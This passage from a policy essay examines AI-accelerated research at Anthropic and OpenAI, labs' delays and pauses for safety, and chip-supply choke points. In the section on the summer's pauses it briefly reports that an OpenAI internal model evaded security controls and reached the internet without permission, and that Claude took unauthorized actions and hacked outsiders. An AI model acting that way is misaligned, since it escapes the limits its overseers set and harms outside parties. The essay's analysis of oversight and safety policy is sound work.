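METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning and have to trust METR. The redactions are an attempt to keep c low. Anthropic evidently believes that its knowledge would be valuable to competitors, so some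 acceleration is likely whenever that knowledge gets out, for example with departing staff.

METR's finding is relevant to both T and s in the delay model. It matters for T because faster progress brings every threshold nearer. It matters for s because a lab that has doubled its speed supplies a larger share of progress than before, unless its rivals have sped up as much. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have improved the estimate of s, but Anthropic dropped that check midway. The study compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show what other labs would have done without Anthropic.

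There is also some doubt about what METR measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic has simply had the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning that OpenAI had a year earlier. On that account, each lab doubled its speed once, and Anthropic happened to do so when AI coding agents were getting good. Outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted evidence resolves this.

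Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80 per cent. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible lab gives them more chips for experiments. With the exponents above, labour alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the speed of progress. If the lab also doubled its research compute, labour would only have to double. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half after allowing for the extra compute. METR's confident statement was about training compute, so the two claims don't directly conflict. If Tadepalli is right, more of Anthropic's contribution comes from chips, which its rivals could buy, and r should be higher.

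In a post on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but it may be worth less if AI writes longer programs to do the same job.

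METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company's August report that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's loss figures cover a different lab and leave out reinforcement learning. The company measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain, who found the sevenfold speed-up, fitted two straight lines to the results, excluding OpenAI's latest internal model, and placed the change of pace in February 2026.

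Loss fails to measure much of what makes a model dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that difference equals almost a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

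The sudden fall may be partly an artefact. OpenAI's sample is small, and the score may also reflect a change in how the company divides text into tokens, the units that a model predicts. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. METR has since tried to explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while broader capability indices do not. Its tentative answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

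*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. It suggests that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had not been able to exploit. Gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

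If gw is right, the episode is a warning that a pause may delay progress by less than its length. It would be an example of a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump once training resumes. OpenAI's pretraining stalled for two years, but the company made up much of the lost ground in months. The delay model assumes that a lab's missing effort is lost permanently, but some of the chips and ideas may still be available when training resumes. The delays in the table are therefore probably too long for a lab that stops and later restarts.

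Loss can't be used to measure a lab's share of the frontier, because labs use different data and divide text differently, so their scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, also falls over time, but its level can't be compared with OpenAI's. The curves could eventually show whether one lab speeds up soon after another. OpenAI's break came about four months after Anthropic's acceleration began. A critic might take this as a sign that Anthropic spurred OpenAI on, but four months is a short time to plan and carry out a major training run, and according to gw, most of the research was older than that.

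### What a month is worth when AI does the research

AI-assisted research changes the value of a lead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. Better methods are only one source of progress, so if overall progress doubled while training compute grew at its old rate, methods must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the figure today may be about 10.

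Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12, but such reports are weak evidence. In an earlier survey, employees described themselves as about four times more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* then asked Anthropic to reveal the survey question and how long people had spent answering it.

Whether the process will keep speeding up is less certain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes it as a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He has changed his mind only a little about the second link, because labs could still run short of compute for experiments. A doubling of speed shows that they have not hit that limit yet.

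Faster research shortens the calendar delay from one lab's withdrawal. If the dangerous capability is one year away instead of three, each delay in the first table shrinks to a third, or about 5 days, 4 weeks and 11 weeks. But when progress runs at ten times its old pace, a lab one month ahead has a lead that would once have taken ten months to build. Its rival will have the same model a month later, but in that month the leader might be able to do things the rival can't counter, which was Bauschard's test of when a lead matters.

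The lead may also become harder to close. A follower can study and distil a model that the leader sells, but not one that the leader keeps for its own research. Hiring the leader's staff and renting its chips wouldn't give the follower that model, so r falls as the model does more of the research. The leader's share of effective effort, s, also rises. If one lab's effective effort doubled while its rivals' stayed the same, its share would rise from a quarter to two fifths. With r at 0.2 and no reaction from rivals, its withdrawal would then delay a capability one year away by 2.6 months, compared with 1.4 months before the doubling.

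This happens only if one lab's internal models are clearly better than everyone else's. If OpenAI and Google have private models that speed up their researchers as much as Anthropic's do, the shares stay roughly where they were. Public benchmarks can't show whether they do, because these models are unreleased. METR has examined this kind of acceleration in depth at Anthropic, but it would need similar access to the other leading labs over the same months to find out whether Anthropic is pulling away.

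## Whether labs have given up speed for safety

Few outsiders can measure a lab's speed as METR did at Anthropic, so people mostly judge labs by their promises and by what they give up to keep them. Some sacrifices slow the race much more than others. A lab that postpones a training run, or keeps its newest model out of its own research, slows the frontier at least a little. A lab that finishes a model but doesn't sell it gives up revenue and slows the spread of the capability, though its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Filters, audits and political fights can make AI safer without slowing the race.

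| When | Lab | Action | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Anthropic | Kept the first Claude for safety research | Release |
| 2022–23 | OpenAI | Tested GPT-4 for about six months | Release |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Withheld Mythos-class models from general use | Release |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused parts of its work on Astra | Research |
| By September 2026 | Anthropic | Paused some training | Research |
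| September 2026 | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models | Research |
| From September 2026 | Anthropic | Funded and admitted outside evaluators | Nothing directly |
| November 2026–January 2027 | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model | Research |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Moved over 100 more technical staff to safety | Research |

### OpenAI's charter and Musk's signature

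OpenAI made the most drastic promise, committing in its April 2018 charter to stop competing with any value-aligned project that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition, and the promise has not slowed anything so far. OpenAI decides for itself which projects are value-aligned, and a company that considers itself more careful than its competitors will rarely find one that qualifies. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and discussed a merger with Anthropic, but no merger followed. The clause is also better suited to a race with one clear leader. When the top labs are a month or two apart, if a rival is close to AGI,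 OpenAI probably is too, and it can then say that no rival got close first.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a pause. He signed the letter and kept building the company. When he launched xAI publicly that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

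xAI kept to the letter's terms all the same. The proposed ceiling was GPT-4, and xAI's first model, which it released that November, scored below GPT-4 on the company's own tests. But a pause with that ceiling would have cost a newcomer nothing, while its established rivals stood still. Musk had warned about AI for years, so he may well have meant what he signed. His signature still isn't evidence that he would give up speed, because it never required him to.

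### The first Claude and an unwritten promise

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and released it in March 2023. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Amodei's complaint that OpenAI had not developed the technology responsibly enough. Holding Claude back may have been one of Anthropic's most expensive decisions, since ChatGPT took most of the consumer market in the meantime. The decision delayed a product but did not stop Anthropic from training larger models.

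Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023 that it generally kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It said it was releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A month later, TechCrunch described a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can keep its methods secret while it builds such a model. But investors were paying for a lead, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could have gained one without advancing the frontier.

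The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, whose benchmark results put it ahead of GPT-4. Some people who worried about AI risk accused the company of breaking a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its early investors, said he had understood that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled coming away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones.

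Anthropic had published no such commitment. In its March 2023 statement, it gave a reason for not publishing research, and a company can fail to achieve what it wishes for without breaking a promise. But two well-informed people are unlikely to have misunderstood the same point by accident, and the belief was useful to Anthropic, which was recruiting and raising money among people who feared a race.

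Claude 3 probably did little to speed up AI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, so Anthropic needed about a year and a half to pass it, and OpenAI responded with GPT-4o two months later. The broken understanding that Anthropic would stay behind matters more now that the company regularly sets records, because it never had a written obligation to do so.

### The commitment to pause, and its removal

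The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of danger with a set of protections. Anthropic committed to pause training if its models reached a level before the matching protections were ready. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

This was a promise to slow research, because it covered training as well as release, and it held regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did. Anthropic never announced a pause under it. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the third level of protection, so it applied that level and released the model. Shortly beforehand, it had removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from that level's security requirements.

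A rule like this can work without ever causing a pause, because the prospect of one gives a company a strong reason to have its protections ready in time. Anthropic did build new filters for Opus 4. But a company that writes its own rule can also meet a deadline by changing what the rule requires, and the insider clause suggests that Anthropic did some of that too.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment, partly because it worried about less careful competitors and its tests were ambiguous. It also had a political reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would make policies like its own mandatory for everyone, but the US government had prioritized competitiveness and economic growth instead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. It relies on regular public risk reports and published safety goals instead of the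 threat of a pause.

Anthropic's revised policy, quoted by Axios, keeps a weaker promise to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This makes sense for a company that plans to use up its lead by pausing, because it would pause only while doing so didn't let a competitor move ahead. But it doesn't require Anthropic to pause in a close race, and the race has been close for years. The old rule would have applied in a close race, when competition makes a lab most likely to take risks.

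### Mythos and the summer's pauses

Amodei's best example of delaying a release for safety is Mythos. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make any generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Before June, it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

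*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) dates the general release to 9 June. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody published a technique that allegedly bypassed Fable's safety controls. The Next Web reports that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, and that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic thought the technique exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Unlike the company's own four-month wait, this second interruption was not voluntary.

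The wait gave defenders valuable time. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, and for roughly half of that time only the partners had access to Mythos. Competitors also couldn't distil Mythos during the wait, because they couldn't query it.

It is much less clear that the wait slowed research. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos while the public could not, and chips that weren't serving customers could run experiments. Rivals also had good evidence of what a lab could achieve before most of their engineers could try the model, since Amodei wrote in June that an early version had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

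Labs began to slow research publicly that August. OpenAI said it was pausing some work on a model called Astra, which Axios described as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model evaded security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

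Anthropic had similar trouble. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. A reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The engineers' transfers began in April, according to Fortune (2026).

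Product engineers mostly build things for customers, so moving them probably had little effect on the frontier. Reassigning pretraining researchers and pausing training did slow it, if only briefly. Neither company had promised unconditionally to pause at the time, which counts against the idea that labs will never stop without such a promise. But both were responding to models that had broken out of their limits. They deserve credit for that response, though we learn little from it about whether they would have slowed down if the models had stayed within those limits.

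### What the evaluators cost

Anthropic began to carry out its promise of embedded evaluators in the autumn. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year, or about half a per cent of what Anthropic was spending on computing by the third quarter of 2026.

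Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Another evaluator, SecureBio, specialises in biological risks. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

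Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it. METR fits that description better than Accenture, which helps companies and governments deploy AI and so could lose work if it found frontier models too dangerous to use.

OpenAI has not gone as far. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

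Having evaluators in the building does not delay a training run, though they could confirm to rivals that a lab had really delayed one.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode AI, wrote on 19 October 2026 that Anthropic was still avoiding the heart of the complaints against it. He made nine criticisms, which Mowshowitz lists. Four concern scaling:

- Anthropic has a team designing its own chips.
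- It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks.
- Anthropic spends heavily on compute to accelerate its own AI research.

Calvin also objected to the removal of the pause commitment, and to a separate "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding on models Anthropic uses internally. His other complaints were about Anthropic's conduct in Washington. The company had told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. It had also said that nobody could do safety from second place, and had circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

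Amodei replied two days later. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the three Washington matters better, and defended its policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He said the scaling items were ordinary business from before his call to pace the frontier.

The timing is a reasonable defence against a charge of hypocrisy, since a company can change its mind about speed after signing contracts. But it doesn't answer the charge of acceleration, because the chips will be just as fast whenever Anthropic ordered them. By September, Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion a quarter. At that rate, $500 billion would last more than 12 years, so unless the deals run for that long, Anthropic expects to spend much faster.

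Amodei then offered nine choices of his own from the past year that he considered commercially costly and good for safety. In most of them, Anthropic gave up money or political goodwill. It supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its biological safeguards are so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against it. It published long reports on its models' risks, Amodei wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company recently gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

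Anthropic gave up Pentagon business on principle, and a competitor took it almost at once. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its own models for use on classified networks. It says it has many of the same worries as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for surveillance.

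Two more items on the list slow other developers. Anthropic backs export controls on chips, which hold back Chinese developers, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which may make distillation a little harder. The Mythos delay slowed a release, but none of the nine items plainly slowed Anthropic's own capability research.

Amodei's list is therefore a good answer to people who doubt that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The list does little to answer Calvin's points about chips and automated research, because those concern speed.

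### The six-week delay

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if Anthropic passed a threshold without the matching protections, but the new policy let Anthropic decide what to do.

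In an essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because its alignment and security were not yet good enough for training the next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the delay will get longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January. Delaying training because protections aren't ready follows reasoning very close to that of the rule Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier.

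Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That figure comes from Amodei's essay, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and is on top of dozens moved in recent months. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, describes the larger transfer as a plan. Many of these people would otherwise have been building stronger models, unlike the product engineers who moved in the spring. The earlier dozens moved indefinitely, and if the new group does the same, the transfer could slow Anthropic for longer than the postponement of its training run.

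Amodei also disclosed two smaller restrictions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported under the headline *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This pause slows customers more than researchers. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. That affects research directly, because staff who can't fully use the model get little help from it in building its successor.

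Six weeks is a long delay for Anthropic because, as Amodei notes, its American rivals are rarely more than a few months away. If CA23 is right that Anthropic leads by less than a month, it could lose first place. The effect on the frontier is much smaller. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland's median estimate is that the postponed run will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Similarly, under the simple delay model, a lab with a quarter of the frontier effort that stopped all of its capability work for six weeks would delay the frontier by about six days, and Anthropic has stopped only part of its work.

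The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research may matter more, because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to the wait while AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rest on modelling by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the legally required 60-day wait Amodei recommends would delay superintelligence by about four months, far less than the extra year or two he hopes for.

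Those estimates could be too low if other labs wait too. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. When both leading labs hold back at about the same time, neither falls far behind the other, and fewer people are advancing the frontier. OpenAI's reasons were different and nobody has announced an agreement, but this is the closest the labs have come to the outcome they both say they want.

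Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's had been volatile since the company went public, but the rise is a counterexample to the claim that investors would punish any delay.

Sceptics question how much of a sacrifice the delay is. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that somebody inside the company would probably expose its public claim if it were false. That is some reassurance, but employees might honestly disagree about when the run would otherwise have started. METR could compare the delay with the original training schedule if Anthropic lets it see the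 schedule and publish its findings.

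## Whether large clusters weaken or strengthen chip choke points

A voluntary delay lasts only as long as the lab wants it to. A government that controlled the supply of chips could slow every lab at once, including those that never agreed to a delay, which is why Suleyman included choke points in his plan for buying time. A large cluster affects that plan both as a big order for the chip industry and as a building that inspectors can find.

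### The chain from ASML to the power station

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor, with no alternative at a comparable scale. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names AMD as its main competitor.

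Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each market by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Lithography scores 10,000, packaging 8,100 and memory 4,174, but cloud computing scores only 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. Control over AI is therefore much more concentrated among the labs' suppliers than among the labs.

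| Link | Main suppliers | Who could restrict it | How soon training would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Years |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Months |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Months |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Months |
| Data centres | Cloud companies, labs | The host country | The same day |
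| Electricity | Utilities | Regulators, local authorities | Years for new sites, at once for a disconnection |

The timings are rough. The United States appears so often because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. China has its own choke point because it produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, so labs might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Stopping chip deliveries would work faster. If the stock of chips normally doubles every year, a complete halt would leave labs with half the compute they would otherwise have had after one year, and a quarter after two years. An order to the data centres could end a training run the same day. Cutting off their electricity would be just as quick, but it would also cut off service to the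 site's customers.

Raising the price of a scarce part would do very little to slow a lab because, as Akimitsu points out, each upstream input is a small share of the final cost. A government has to withhold the part altogether to do that.

### What a lab's orders pay for

New orders for Nvidia's B300 chip take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). In the short run, a lab that cancelled its order would mainly shorten another buyer's wait.

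In the longer run, orders pay for expansion. The Singapore company DayOne recently raised about $3.67 billion more for data centres in Malaysia. Developers raise such money partly by showing banks long leases with large customers, as 황 (2026) explains in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다* for the Korean site iNews24. DayOne earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. This is good evidence that one company's demand can get data centres built. Chipmakers presumably expand for similar reasons, but it is hard to tell how much of a new factory any one lab's orders pay for.

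New chip factories matter more to a future slowdown than new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because a factory can produce chips for many years. A government that wanted to cap the chip supply later would have to restrict factories that were already making money.

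A larger stock of chips also makes it more dangerous to lose track of a small share of them. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. If inspectors lose track of 1 per cent of a million chips, the missing 10,000 might be enough for a training run at the low end of that range, while 1 per cent of ten million might be enough for one at the high end. Barnett also thinks governments could track new chips considerably more easily than chips that suppliers have already sold.

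The models a cluster produces may weaken control more than its chips do. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few of them. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, closing the cluster comes too late to keep the model from being used, and other governments may be unable to check that its owner has deleted every copy.

Growth also creates companies rich enough to fight limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia had also long opposed limits on overseas data centres, but the US government imposed some in November 2026. It did so only days after Nvidia's chief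 executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal, so the case may not show that governments can usually overrule a rich chipmaker. Barnett counts company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but considers it reversible.

### What inspectors gain from large sites

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which Barnett says makes tracking much easier. The writer Sebastian Mallaby calls training clusters "massive, visible, and regulatable" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. Epoch AI can already estimate the size of these clusters without going inside. Colossus 2 has as much computing power as almost 2,000 clusters of 750 H100 chips each, and one huge site is far easier to inspect than 2,000 small ones.

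*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that watching data centres may be enough for a government that regulates its own companies. Rival states have more reason to build secret sites or split a training run among many small ones. For agreements between rival states, the paper recommends tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips.

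Whether a lab's cluster makes chips easier to control depends on where the chips would otherwise have gone. If they would have gone to hundreds of small companies, the cluster makes inspection easier. If nobody would have made them without the lab's order, the cluster adds chips that inspectors must track. Inspectors can at least see these chips, which is better than adding to a hidden stock, but their job would be easier without them.

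Large sites will also become less important as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slowest rate and about 28 at the fastest. Inspecting large sites could remain useful for several years at the slowest rate, but at the fastest, inspectors could soon catch only the runs that advanced the frontier, while anyone with a small cluster could reproduce today's models.

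### The overhang argument

Supporters of steady scaling also object that a pause would create a compute overhang as unused chips piled up. Sam Altman made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay on OpenAI's website. He thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly, partly because an early start would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump.

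An example shows when he is right. Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles every year, the largest training run always uses the same share of it, and governments stop frontier training for two years. The table shows the size of the largest possible run, with today's set to 1.

| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Training stops, chip purchases continue | 1 | None | 4 | 8 | 16 |
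| Training and chip purchases both stop | 1 | None | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If a pause stops training but not chip purchases, the first run after it is four times the size of the last one before it, and nobody has had the chance to study a model in between. Altman worried about this jump. After that, labs can train models as large as if there had been no pause. If the pause also stops purchases, the first run is no larger than the last one before it, and every later size arrives two years late.

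That delay depends on what the chip factories do. If they keep producing chips and store them until the pause ends, labs can buy the whole stock at once, and the jump returns. A pause on purchases would therefore have to limit production as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to check that factories have shut down.

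Research during a pause could also cause a jump. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, then after two years each chip could do the work of nine. The first training run after the pause would have 36 times the effective compute of the last one before it if chip purchases had continued, and nine times if they had stopped. Research would probably slow down without new frontier models to learn from, but Barnett still thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

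A government that can stop training can also let it resume in steps, for example by capping each run at twice the size of the one before. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a pause that collapses than against one that ends as planned. It is also weak against short delays. If the stock of chips doubles every year, it grows by about 8 per cent during a six-week delay like Anthropic's.

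The main objection to labs making this argument is that their own orders add to the stock of chips. The danger of an overhang is a reason to stop buying chips when training stops, not a reason to continue both. Altman could reply that others would have bought the chips anyway, but ChatGPT's success was a large part of why they wanted so many. In February 2024, a year after his essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking investors for an expansion of the world's chip production that could cost trillions of dollars. That expansion would make the jump in AI capabilities after any later pause larger.

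Buyers who expect a limit may also stock up before it starts. Gordon noted in September 2023 that Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips ahead of new US controls. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported a similar rush to rent chips abroad a week before the latest US rule took effect. A government could remove much of the incentive by counting toward the limit every chip a company acquired after some date before the announcement.

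### Whom the existing controls slow

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, thinks this threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

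The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, relied heavily on Nvidia chips abroad to develop its model Kimi K3, KIberblick reports. If it loses access to those chips entirely, it expects to release major models a year or more apart instead of every six months, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

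In 2023, Chinese companies could buy the H800, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Suleyman guessed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that year that relying on the H800 slowed them by 30 to 50 per cent. But he didn't think it held them back much, because they could link the weaker chips together and buy 50 per cent more of them. He expected losing access to the next generation of chips to be a much bigger obstacle.

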